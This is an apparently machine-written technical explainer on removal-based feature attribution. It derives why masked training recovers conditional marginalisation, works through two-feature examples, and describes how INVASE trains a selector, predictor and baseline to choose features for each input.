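# Training models on masked inputs to read off feature importance: INVASE and its relation to conditional marginalisation

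## What it means to remove a feature from a model

A predictive machine-learning model usually takes a fixed list of measurements as input. Each measurement, such as a patient's age, a blood-test result or the brightness of one pixel, is called a feature. The model predicts a label, such as whether the patient has heart failure or which digit an image shows. A classifier is a model whose labels come from a short list of options. It outputs a probability for each option, such as 0.8 for heart failure and 0.2 for no heart failure. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until these probabilities fit a large set of examples with known labels.

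The most accurate classifiers, especially neural networks, have formulas too complicated to read, so they don't help a doctor who gets the 0.8 and may want to know which measurements it depends on. Many methods try to answer this by measuring feature importance, which is how much each feature matters to a prediction. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 such methods, including several of the most popular, that remove features and measure how the output changes. These methods differ in which output they measure (the predicted probability or the model's error), how they combine the results into scores, and what counts as removing a feature. The last choice alone can determine whether a feature is scored as decisive or negligible.

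Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be an input with $d$ features. Let $S$ be the set of features to keep, $x_S$ their values, and $\bar S$ the set of features to remove. We can also write $S$ as a mask, a vector of zeros and ones. With four features, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) keeps the first and the last. There are $2^d$ possible masks, which is more than a million for twenty features.

### Choosing features for one input at a time

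Statisticians have long selected features globally, using one list for the whole dataset. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced instance-wise feature selection, which chooses features separately for each input. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the label depends on features 1 to 5 for about half of the inputs, and on features 1 and 6 to 9 for the other half. A global list has to include all nine features, though five are enough for any one input. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) notes that when the number of features is capped, choosing them per instance can strictly outperform any fixed subset.

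Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give the formal version. For each input $x$, instance-wise feature selection looks for the smallest set $S$ such that

$$p(Y \mid X_S = x_S) = p(Y \mid X = x).$$

In words, the probabilities for the label $Y$ given only the selected values should equal the probabilities given all the values. The selection must be the smallest one that satisfies the equation, because the full set of features always does. The selected features predict the real label if the probabilities describe the world, and explain an existing model if the probabilities are that model's outputs. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) trains a neural network to select the features.

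The left-hand side of the equation is a prediction from only part of an input, and an ordinary classifier cannot make one.

### Why removal needs a convention

Most models need a value for every feature to make a prediction. A classifier built for ten features, for example, cannot take only nine as input. Anyone who wants to withhold a feature must therefore first specify how to do so, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes. Text is a partial exception, since a sentence with a word deleted is still a sentence. An image with missing pixels is harder to handle, because a convolutional network (the classic design for image recognition) slides its filters over an unbroken grid of pixels.

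Covert and colleagues require any convention for removing features to supply a function $F(x_S)$ that gives an output for every subset $S$, ignores the values of the removed features, and agrees with the original model $f$ when nothing is missing. These requirements exclude some common practices. A mountain in a blurred part of an image, for example, is still recognisable, so the output still depends on the pixels that were meant to be removed. Endless options meet the requirements, but three dominate, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the same three as the most popular.

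The crudest is replacement with a fixed value. Every removed feature gets a stand-in $r$ that someone picked beforehand, such as zero, a grey pixel or the feature's average:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal marginalisation uses many stand-ins and averages the results. In practice one takes other rows of the dataset, copies their values into the empty slots, runs the model on each patched-up input and takes the mean. The stand-ins come from the overall distribution of the removed features, whatever the remaining features happen to be:

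$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Conditional marginalisation also averages, but only over values that go with what remains. If the visible features describe a ninety-year-old, the missing blood pressure comes from ninety-year-olds:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Each of the three rules has several names. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls them a static baseline, an interventional conditional expectation and an observational conditional expectation. Papers that treat realistic data as a surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs call the marginal rule "off-manifold" and the conditional rule "on-manifold".

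### A worked example

Suppose two binary features are each 1 in 50% of cases and agree in 90% of cases. The label is 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model $f$ has learned this rule perfectly.

| First feature | Second feature | Share of the data | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 |

Now consider an input with both features equal to 1, for which the model outputs 1, and remove the second feature.

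Replacement by zero runs the model on (1, 0) and returns 0. Marginal marginalisation sets the second feature to 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, matching its overall frequencies, and returns 0.5. Conditional marginalisation uses only data in which the first feature is 1. The second feature is also 1 in nine out of ten of those cases, so this method returns 0.9.

Removing the second feature lowers the output by 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the convention, so the feature can look decisive or almost redundant for the same model, input and data. If the fixed value had been 1, the output would not have changed. The conditional figure is small because the first feature carries most of the information in the second. It is also the only one of the three that matches a frequency in the data, since the label is 1 in 90% of cases whose first feature is 1.

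### Inputs unlike the training data

The combination (1, 0) is rare in the example, but it does occur, so the model had a chance to learn the right output for it. If the two features always agreed, (1, 0) would never appear in training, and a model that multiplies the two features would fit the data as well as one that copies the first. When both features are 1, replacing the second with zero makes the multiplying model return 0 and the copying model return 1. The measured importance of the second feature then depends on which model training happened to produce, even though no real input could distinguish the two.

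Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make this point in general in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. When features depend on one another, many functions give identical outputs on all realistic data but differ elsewhere. The marginal rule can explain two such functions differently, while the conditional rule must explain them identically because it evaluates the model only on realistic data. As an example of an unrealistic input, they show a handwritten digit with some of its pixels kept and the rest copied from other images, which produces a patchwork unlike real handwriting.

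They also measured the damage on artificial data where the correct explanation was known. Each input had twenty features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary value, except that in the 1% of inputs that were outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to spot the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. With marginal marginalisation, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when there was little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional rule failed far less often. Marginal marginalisation mixes values from different rows, which breaks the agreement between features. The detector had learned to flag broken agreement, so the removal procedure created new outliers. The error rates should not carry over to ordinary tables, because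 this dataset has no structure other than correlation, but the same mechanism applies to any data with strongly related features.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and fed the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image classifier. When half of each image was missing, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which look roughly like a photograph covered in black squares. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, most of the predicted classes had little to do with the picture.

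This directly affects importance scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which scores image regions by switching them off, with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would. The problem is less severe for some designs, such as vision transformers, which process an image as a collection of patches and can leave patches out. Their predictions remained fairly stable when Jain and colleagues did this. But *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) still lists erratic predictions, inflated confidence and unstable scores among the effects of blanking out inputs.

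Conditional marginalisation avoids all this because it replaces the missing features with values that are plausible given the visible ones. But it requires knowing the distribution of the missing features given the visible ones, for every subset of features and every combination of visible values. In the two-feature example, one can read this distribution off a table with four rows. In a dataset of photographs, almost no two images share the same visible half, so counting can't give the distribution and a separate model has to estimate it.

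### Why probability theory favours the conditional rule

A further argument for the conditional rule does not depend on how models behave on strange inputs. Covert and colleagues treat the output $F(x_S)$ as a probability for the label given the visible features. Probabilities for different subsets must then be consistent with each other, which the marginal rule does not guarantee.

In the two-feature example, the marginal rule gives two different values for the overall probability of label 1. When only the first feature is visible, the rule gives 0.5 if that feature is 1 and 0 if it is 0. Each case occurs half of the time, so the overall probability should be 0.25. But when both features are removed, the rule averages the model over the whole dataset and gives 0.45. The conditional rule gives 0.9 and 0 in the same two cases, which average to 0.45, and it also gives 0.45 when both features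 are removed.

Covert and colleagues prove that this is no coincidence. Given a classifier $f$ and a distribution $q$ over its inputs, exactly one way of extending $f$ to all subsets respects the axioms of probability, and it is conditional marginalisation under $q$. The proof is short. Write $f_y(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to label $y$. Then

$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y, x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} f_y(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S).$$

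The first step splits the event by the values of the missing features and adds up the probabilities. The second is the definition of conditional probability. The third holds because the extension must agree with the model when every feature is present. The right-hand side is fully determined, so no other extension can qualify. A similar calculation shows that this extension is consistent, meaning that removing features in two stages gives the same result as removing them together. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums, and a parallel result covers models that predict a number instead of a class.

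Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, since averaging a bad model's predictions gives bad averages. The theorem also takes the distribution $q$ as given, without requiring it to match the data. Drawing each missing feature independently from its own distribution is consistent with a $q$ in which the features are unrelated, and Covert and colleagues count fixed replacement values as consistent with a $q$ that puts all its weight on those values. The axioms favour the conditional rule over these methods only if $q$ must be the distribution of the actual data. Covert and colleagues call that the natural choice, while Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that it makes explanations depend too heavily on the data.

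### Letting the model learn the missing cases

All three conventions start from a trained model and work around its need for complete inputs. Frye and colleagues show that if the model's outputs equal the true probabilities of the label given all features, then conditional marginalisation returns the true probabilities given the visible features, $p(y \mid x_S)$. This suggests another approach, because a model can learn these probabilities from examples without a description of how the hidden features are distributed.

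One solution is to hide features during training, by blanking out some values in each example and training the model to predict the label from the rest. The model also receives the mask, so it can tell a blank from a genuine zero. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version of this by retraining their convolutional networks with half of the patches missing at random, and the retrained networks changed their predictions far less when patches were removed. Whether such a model reaches $p(y \mid x_S)$ exactly depends on the training objective and on how the masks are generated. But because the model has been trained on incomplete inputs and has learned an output for every subset of features, one doesn't need to choose stand-in values for the missing ones.

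## Training a predictor that accepts missing features

A masked predictor is a model trained with some features hidden. It can be almost any kind of model, including an ordinary neural network with a few extra inputs for the mask.

### One training step

Take the two-feature dataset again, in which the label is 1 only when both features are 1. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an example, such as (1, 1) with label 1.
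2. Draw a mask without looking at the example, such as (1, 0), which keeps the first feature and hides the second.
3. Multiply the input by the mask, position by position, so that (1, 1) becomes (1, 0).
4. Feed the model the masked input followed by the mask, which here gives the four numbers 1, 0, 1, 0. The final 0 marks the second feature as missing.
5. Compute the loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the label, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to lower it.

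The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. If the model outputs 0.6 when the label is 1, the loss is about 0.51, and the update raises the output. A later step may draw the example (1, 0), whose label is 0, with the same mask. The model then receives the same four numbers with the opposite label, and the update lowers the output.

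Nine in ten examples whose first feature is 1 have label 1, so training pushes the output up more often than down. For an output $q$, the average loss on these inputs is $-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$. This is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.47 at $q = 0.99$, and lowest at $q = 0.9$, where it is 0.33. Training therefore gives the same 0.9 as conditional marginalisation, without estimating how often the second feature is 1 or running the model on invented values.

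Over all steps together, training looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{M,X,Y}\big[\ell\big(f(X \odot M,\, M),\, Y\big)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the random mask, $X$ the input, $Y$ the label, $\ell$ the loss and $\odot$ elementwise multiplication. An ordinary classifier is the special case where the mask always keeps every feature.

### One problem for each mask

Covert and colleagues prove, in an appendix to *Explaining by Removing*, that the best possible model under this objective performs conditional marginalisation. The proof starts from independent masks, meaning masks drawn without regard to the input or the label. Independence turns the objective into a weighted sum of separate losses, one for each mask:

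$$\sum_m p(m)\, L_m(f), \qquad \text{where } L_m(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell\big(f(X \odot m,\, m),\, Y\big)\big].$$

Each $L_m(f)$ is the ordinary training loss of a model whose only inputs are the visible features. Since $f$ also receives $m$, it can act as a different function for each mask, so lowering the loss on one mask need not raise it on another. The best $f$ therefore minimises each $L_m$ separately. The probabilities $p(m)$ weight the losses but don't change the best $f$, as long as every mask has nonzero probability.

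One could also train a separate model for each subset of features, as several older importance methods do. Covert and colleagues expect this to give the best approximation, because each model has a simple task, but it doesn't scale to many features. Masked training instead uses a single model for all the subsets.

Now fix one mask, let $S$ be the features it keeps, and write $q(y \mid x_S)$ for the probability that the model gives to label $y$. With cross-entropy, the loss for this mask splits into two parts:

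$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Y \mid X_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid X_S)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X_S)\big)\big] + H(Y \mid X_S).$$

The first part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The second part is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the visible features are known. No model can reduce it, so the minimum lies where the first part vanishes:

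$$f^*(x \odot m, m) = p(Y \mid X_S = x_S).$$

When only the first feature is visible in the two-feature example, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.16. It averages 0.33 over the half of the data where that feature is 1, and it is zero over the other half, where the label is always 0.

Squared error, the usual loss when the label is a number, splits in the same way. For a prediction $h(X_S)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - h(X_S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S] - h(X_S))^2\big].$$

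The cross term is zero because the label's deviations from its conditional mean average to zero for every value of the visible features. Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when $h(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$. So the best output is the average label among cases with the same visible values.

### From best predictions to conditional marginalisation

So far the proof concerns the label, whereas conditional marginalisation averages the output of a model. The law of total expectation connects them: averaging within groups and then across groups gives the overall average. With every feature visible, the best model outputs $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Averaging that output over the hidden features gives

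$$\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The right-hand side is the best masked predictor's output when only $x_S$ is visible. For a classifier, the same calculation applies to the probability of each label. The best masked predictor's output for a partial input therefore equals the conditional marginalisation of its output for complete inputs.

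In the two-feature example, the best masked predictor therefore outputs the labels when both features are visible and the conditional figures given earlier when one or both are hidden.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) add in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* that conditional marginalisation is the only removal rule that always turns an optimal model for all features into an optimal model for the remaining ones. Under any other rule, a perfect classifier can perform worse on partial inputs than the best model for the remaining features would.

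Frye and colleagues checked the connection on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to use ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. With so few possible answers, they could compute conditional marginalisation directly by drawing rows that matched the visible values. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added, averaged over the orders in which features could be added. These gains agreed with the scores from conditional marginalisation of the single forest. The scores were averaged over the whole dataset, so they support the equality less directly than a comparison of outputs for individual inputs would. The forest's accuracy was only 82.2%, which suggests that the relation can hold approximately for an ordinary,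 imperfect model.

### What the proof requires

The result depends on five conditions, and each can fail on its own.

**Independent masks.** If the mask depends on the input, the average for a mask $m$ covers only the inputs that received it, and the best output becomes $p(Y \mid X_S = x_S, M = m)$. The mask can then carry information about the label. *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) gives an extreme case in which the label equals a coin toss and the toss is missing exactly when it came up 1, so a model can predict the label perfectly without ever receiving a 1. INVASE chooses its masks based on the input, and a later section discusses the consequences.

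The loss constrains the model's output only for masks that training draws with positive probability, because any other mask has weight zero in the sum. The model still produces a number for those other masks, but that number depends on how it happens to generalise from the masks it was trained on. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) note in *FastSHAP* that the choice of mask distribution doesn't affect the optimum, but this holds only for masks that the distribution covers. Their formula for the distribution they favour excludes the mask that hides every feature and the mask that hides none. Similarly, training determines the output only for visible values that occur in the data.

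A loss is **strictly proper** if only the true probabilities minimise its average. Cross-entropy and the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label are strictly proper, but absolute error is not. For an input whose label is 1 in 90% of cases, an output of $q$ has an average absolute error of $0.9(1-q) + 0.1q = 0.9 - 0.8q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. A model trained with absolute error would therefore output 1 instead of 0.9, and the second feature would seem to add nothing.

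The proof assumes enough capacity and data, since it compares $f$ with all possible functions and uses exact averages over the data distribution. Real models have a fixed form and a finite training set, and a later section examines empirically how close they come. A fixed form can prevent a match even with unlimited data, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that only two masks occur, "first feature only" and "both", each half of the time. The model is a weighted sum with one coefficient per feature, plus a constant that may differ between the masks. Under squared error, the best coefficient for the first feature is 0.9 when only that feature is visible, because it also carries information about the second, and 0.5 when both are visible. The model must use the same coefficient for both masks, and the best single value is about 0.79. When only the first feature is visible and equals 1, the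 model outputs 0.85 instead of 0.9.

*Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020) shows that filling the gaps with constants and then fitting a linear model doesn't generally give the best predictions, even when the label is a weighted sum of the features and the features are normally distributed. Bertsimas and colleagues address this by letting each coefficient depend on the mask. A large enough neural network can learn this dependence itself, since it can combine the mask with the visible values.

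The proof treats $f$ as a separate function for each mask, so the model must be able to tell which features are missing and which have real values.

### Missing or zero

Without step 4's extra inputs, a zero is the only sign that a feature is hidden. The masks "first feature only" and "both" are again assumed to be equally likely. The model can now receive (1, 0) either because the second feature is hidden or because it is visible and its value is 0.

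| How the model comes to receive (1, 0) | Share of training steps | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The first feature is 1 and the mask hides the second | 25% | 90% |
| Both features are visible and the second really is 0 | 2.5% | 0% |

The model can't separate these cases, so the best it can do is output the share of label 1 in the mixture, which is $0.225 / 0.275$, or about 0.82. This is wrong for both inputs, since the masked input should get 0.9 and the real input (1, 0) should get 0. For the input (1, 1), the measured drop from masking the second feature would be 0.18 instead of 0.1. The classifier would also misclassify complete inputs that it could have classified perfectly.

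Bertsimas and colleagues derive the general formula for a single feature that may be missing. They study imputation, the practice of filling a gap with some value before training a model on the completed data. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the feature was missing, given that the model receives the fill-in value. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible learner, the output at that value is

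$$\alpha \cdot (\text{best prediction if missing}) + (1 - \alpha) \cdot (\text{best prediction if real}).$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is $0.25/0.275$, or about 0.91, so the formula gives $0.91 \times 0.9 + 0.09 \times 0$, again about 0.82. The prediction for missing values is right in general only if $\alpha = 1$, so that the model can recognise every imputed value, or "de-impute", as Bertsimas and colleagues put it.

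The usual advice to use realistic replacement values applies to models trained only on complete inputs. A model trained with gaps does best with replacements that cannot be mistaken for data. For a feature with a few possible values, this means treating "missing" as an additional value. On 41 datasets, Bertsimas and colleagues compared this with filling in the most common value. With artificial labels, filling in the most common value lowered average accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06. With real labels they found no significant difference, and they suggest that small samples and limited models may hide the effect.

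Continuous features avoid the exact form of this problem. If blood pressure can take any value in a range, the probability that a patient's reading exactly equals the fill-in value is zero, so $\alpha$ is 1 even without a mask. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) proves that filling gaps with a constant such as the average allows optimal predictions when the gaps carry no information. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) extends this to almost all fill-in rules and to every pattern of missingness. Both results assume a flexible enough learner with unlimited data. They are plausible geometrically. With three features, complete inputs spread through a three-dimensional space, inputs with one gap fall on surfaces, and inputs with two gaps fall on curves, so a learner can in principle treat each of these sets differently.

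The ideal predictor is hard to learn in practice because its output may jump at the fill-in value, while most models tend towards smooth functions. If missing readings are filled in with 120, for example, an input of exactly 120 that stands for "unknown" needs a different output from a real reading of 120.001. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, suggest that a mask given as extra input acts as a switch that makes such jumps easier to represent.

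Their experiments fit this explanation. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 datasets and compared several ways of filling the gaps, with and without the mask as an extra input. The mask generally improved predictions, even though randomly placed gaps contain no information about the label. As a control, they shuffled the mask within each example, which preserves the number of missing values but not their positions. The shuffled mask made two neural networks worse and left XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, unchanged. The real mask therefore helps because it shows which values are missing, not just how many.

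They also found that filling in missing values more accurately improves predictions only slightly. Raising the share of variance explained (R²) by 0.1 for the filled values typically raised it by 0.01 or less for the predictions, and the gain was even smaller when the model received the mask. These results support the idea that a model trained on inputs with missing features can do without a good model of the missing values. However, they concern overall prediction error, so they don't show that the output is right for each subset of features.

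Researchers mark missing features in several ways. Some use a mask token, a value that never occurs in the data. Frye and colleagues use −1, and Jethani and colleagues, in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, require a token outside the range of every feature. Others give the model the mask itself as an extra input, called a mask indicator. Covert and colleagues did both for census data, setting hidden features to −1 and appending the mask, and report that the mask improved the fit. For digit images, they set hidden pixels to zero and added the mask as an extra channel. For gene measurements, they replaced hidden values with each gene's average and also supplied the mask.

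The proof works with either a token or an indicator, because both reveal the mask completely. They differ in how much computation they need and how easily a model learns from them. An indicator doubles the number of inputs, as Le Morvan and Varoquaux point out. Some models handle missing values themselves. SAINT, a neural network for tables, learns a separate internal representation of "missing" for each feature. XGBoost sends examples with a missing value down whichever branch of a decision tree gives the lowest error. Le Morvan and Varoquaux leave open which encoding works best.

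### Training a surrogate for an existing model

A masked predictor learns from labels. A hospital that already uses a classifier may instead want to know what that classifier's outputs depend on, including where it is wrong. A surrogate serves this purpose. It is a masked predictor $g$ whose training target is the output of the existing model $f$ on the complete input:

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{M,X}\big[\ell\big(g(X \odot M,\, M),\, f(X)\big)\big].$$

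The training step is the same as before, except that the existing model's output replaces the label, so the training examples don't need labels.

With independent masks, the objective again splits into one problem per mask. For squared error, substituting $f(X)$ for $Y$ in the earlier decomposition gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S] - g(X_S))^2\big],$$

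so the best surrogate is

$$g^*(x \odot m, m) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

This is conditional marginalisation of $f$ by definition, so the law of total expectation isn't needed. The surrogate has to be optimal for its own task, but $f$, the model it imitates, can be arbitrarily inaccurate.

For classifiers, Covert and colleagues use a "soft" cross-entropy, which compares two lists of probabilities instead of a list and a single label:

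$$H(a, b) = -\sum_j a_j \log b_j.$$

Here $a$ is the output of the existing model and $b$ that of the surrogate. The expression is linear in $a$, so for fixed visible values, the average loss over the hidden features equals the loss against the average output $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The surrogate minimises this loss by outputting that average. *FastSHAP* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs, which differs from this loss only by a term that does not depend on the surrogate, so the optimum is the same.

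The lowest possible loss is usually above zero, because the visible features don't fully determine the output of the existing model. For the survey data on drug use, Frye and colleagues could calculate the minimum mean squared error, which was 0.0436. Their trained surrogate reached 0.0441. Without the minimum for comparison, a reader could not tell whether the surrogate was good.

The main alternative is to train a generative model, which produces plausible values for the hidden features, and then average the existing model's outputs over many of these values. One generative model can serve every classifier that uses the same data, while a surrogate must be trained separately for each classifier. But the surrogate needs only a single run to produce its output, and Frye and colleagues needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations with it to reach the same precision.

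### Data, predictor or existing model

A score computed by hiding features can describe the data, the masked predictor or an existing model. The three scores are the same if every model is optimal, but otherwise they can differ for the same input.

For example, in the data for the weighted-sum model above, the label is 1 in 90% of cases where the first feature is 1. With the second feature hidden, the model outputs 0.85 for these cases, which reflects how it handles a missing feature. With both features visible, it outputs 0.98 for (1, 1) and 0.71 for (1, 0). Averaging these outputs in the proportions in which the two inputs occur gives 0.95, which is the conditional marginalisation of the full-input model. A sufficiently flexible surrogate trained on the full-input outputs would also return 0.95.

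For someone who intends to use the masked predictor itself, 0.85 correctly describes what will happen when the second feature is unavailable. Someone studying how heart failure relates to blood tests needs only the first kind of number, and uses the predictor to estimate it. A masked predictor trained on labels can mislead someone examining a classifier already in use, because it doesn't reproduce that classifier's mistakes.

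Suppose the existing classifier copies the first feature. For the input (1, 0) it outputs 1, although the label is 0. With only the first feature visible and equal to 1, its surrogate also outputs 1, while a masked predictor trained on labels outputs 0.9. The surrogate is the right tool here, but it can make the second feature appear informative even though the classifier ignores it. The surrogate's output rises from 0.5 with both features hidden to 0.9 with only the second visible and equal to 1, because the first feature is then also 1 in nine out of ten cases.

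Frye and colleagues describe this as the difference between a model's dependence on the information in a feature and its algebraic dependence on the feature. They regard capturing dependence on information as an advantage. To test this, they trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people. Marginal marginalisation gave sex an importance of zero in the new network, while conditional marginalisation, using a generative model, gave similar explanations for both networks.

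The conditional result is more useful to an auditor looking for discrimination, because a network can reconstruct sex from features such as marital status and still treat men and women differently. But it doesn't show whether the network uses the sex column directly. Covert and colleagues recommend conditional removal for finding relationships in the data and hidden influences on a model. They suggest that interventional approaches, such as marginal marginalisation, may be better for users who want to know how a model computes its predictions.

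## How INVASE learns which features to select

A masked predictor gives an output for any subset of features, but it doesn't show which subset matters for a particular input. Yoon and colleagues built INVASE (instance-wise variable selection) to find that subset using a second neural network, the selector. The selector receives the complete input and outputs which features to keep. INVASE trains the selector jointly with a masked predictor, using the selector's output as the predictor's mask.

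### A price for every feature

The goal is the one that defines instance-wise feature selection: for each input $x$, find the smallest set $S(x)$ whose values leave the label's probabilities unchanged. Exact equality is a poor training target, because a near miss fails just as a bad miss does. Yoon and colleagues therefore replace it with a loss that grows with the mismatch:

$$L(S) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid X_{S(X)})\big) + \lambda\,|S(X)|\Big].$$

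The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label's probabilities given all features and its probabilities given only the selected ones. It is zero when the original condition holds. The second term adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each selected feature, so keeping a feature lowers the total only if dropping it would raise the divergence by more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, a feature has to raise the probability of the true label by about 10% on geometric average.

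In the earlier two-feature dataset, the features agree in 90% of cases and the label is 1 only when both are 1. For the input (1, 1) and $\lambda = 0.2$, the four possible selections have the following losses.

| Features kept | Probability of label 1 | Divergence | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| First only | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Second only | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
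| Neither | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Keeping one feature minimises the objective, although the original equality requires both. If $\lambda$ were below 0.105, keeping both would minimise it, and if $\lambda$ were above 0.69, keeping neither would. So the selection depends on $\lambda$ as well as on the data. It also need not be unique. Either feature does equally well here, so if a selector keeps the first and drops the second, that doesn't mean the second is irrelevant.

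The best selection changes with the input. For (1, 0), the second feature alone determines the label, because no input containing a zero has label 1. Keeping only that feature gives a loss of 0.2, while keeping only the first gives a loss of 2.5.

### Three networks

This loss cannot be minimised directly because there are too many masks to try, about $10^{30}$ for 100 features, and the probabilities in the divergence are unknown. INVASE handles both problems by training three networks together.

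The selector outputs a probability $\pi_i(x)$ for each feature. A separate biased coin toss for each feature then decides whether to keep it, so the probability of a whole mask $m$ is

$$\pi(m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \pi_i(x)^{m_i}\,\big(1 - \pi_i(x)\big)^{1 - m_i}.$$

For example, if the selector outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for two features, the mask (1, 0) has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The predictor $f$ is a masked predictor of the kind described in the previous section. It receives the input with zeros in place of the hidden features, together with the mask, and trains with cross-entropy on the true labels:

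$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\,\mathbb{E}_{M \sim \pi(\cdot \mid X)}\big[-\log f_Y(X \odot M,\, M)\big].$$

The third network, the baseline $b$, is an ordinary classifier that receives every feature and also trains with cross-entropy. It estimates $p(y \mid x)$, while the predictor estimates $p(y \mid x_S)$.

The predictor's masks are random, but they depend on the input. Suppose the selector reveals a blood-sugar reading with probability 0.95 for patients with diabetes and 0.05 for everyone else. The mask is still sampled at random, but the presence of a reading is now strong evidence of diabetes, whatever its value. Early in training, while the selection probabilities are similar for all inputs, the masks are nearly independent of the input. As the selector becomes more certain, they come closer to being a fixed function of it. Covert and colleagues point out that INVASE therefore lacks the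 independence that their proof requires and may approximate conditional marginalisation poorly.

Under joint training, the predictor is also trained mostly on the masks that the selector samples often, so its outputs for other masks may be inaccurate. The selector's updates are then unlikely to make those other masks more probable, even if a well-trained predictor could give accurate outputs for them.

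### Learning from sampled masks

For an example $(x, y)$ and a sampled mask $m$, INVASE computes a cost:

$$c(x, y, m) = -\log f_y(x \odot m,\, m) + \log b_y(x) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

Here $f_y$ and $b_y$ are the probabilities that the predictor and the baseline assign to the true label. The first two terms use a single label to estimate the divergence. For one example the estimate can be far off or even negative, but its average over many labels approaches the divergence if both networks output the true probabilities.

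The selector should learn to make masks that give a low loss likely. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which traces how a small change in each internal number alters the loss. This doesn't work through the coin tosses that choose the mask, because raising a selection probability from 0.60 to 0.61 usually leaves the sampled mask unchanged, and when the mask does change, it changes abruptly.

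The average cost over all masks, however, varies smoothly with the selector's probabilities. Write $\theta$ for the selector's internal numbers. For one example, the gradient of the average cost, which gives the direction of steepest increase, is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_m \pi(m \mid x)\,c(x,y,m) = \sum_m c(x,y,m)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(m \mid x) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid x)\,c(x,y,m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(m \mid x).$$

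The first step holds because the cost doesn't depend on the selector's parameters $\theta$ once the mask is fixed. The second uses the rule $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The result is again an average over masks, so one sampled mask gives an unbiased estimate and we don't need to go through all $10^{30}$.

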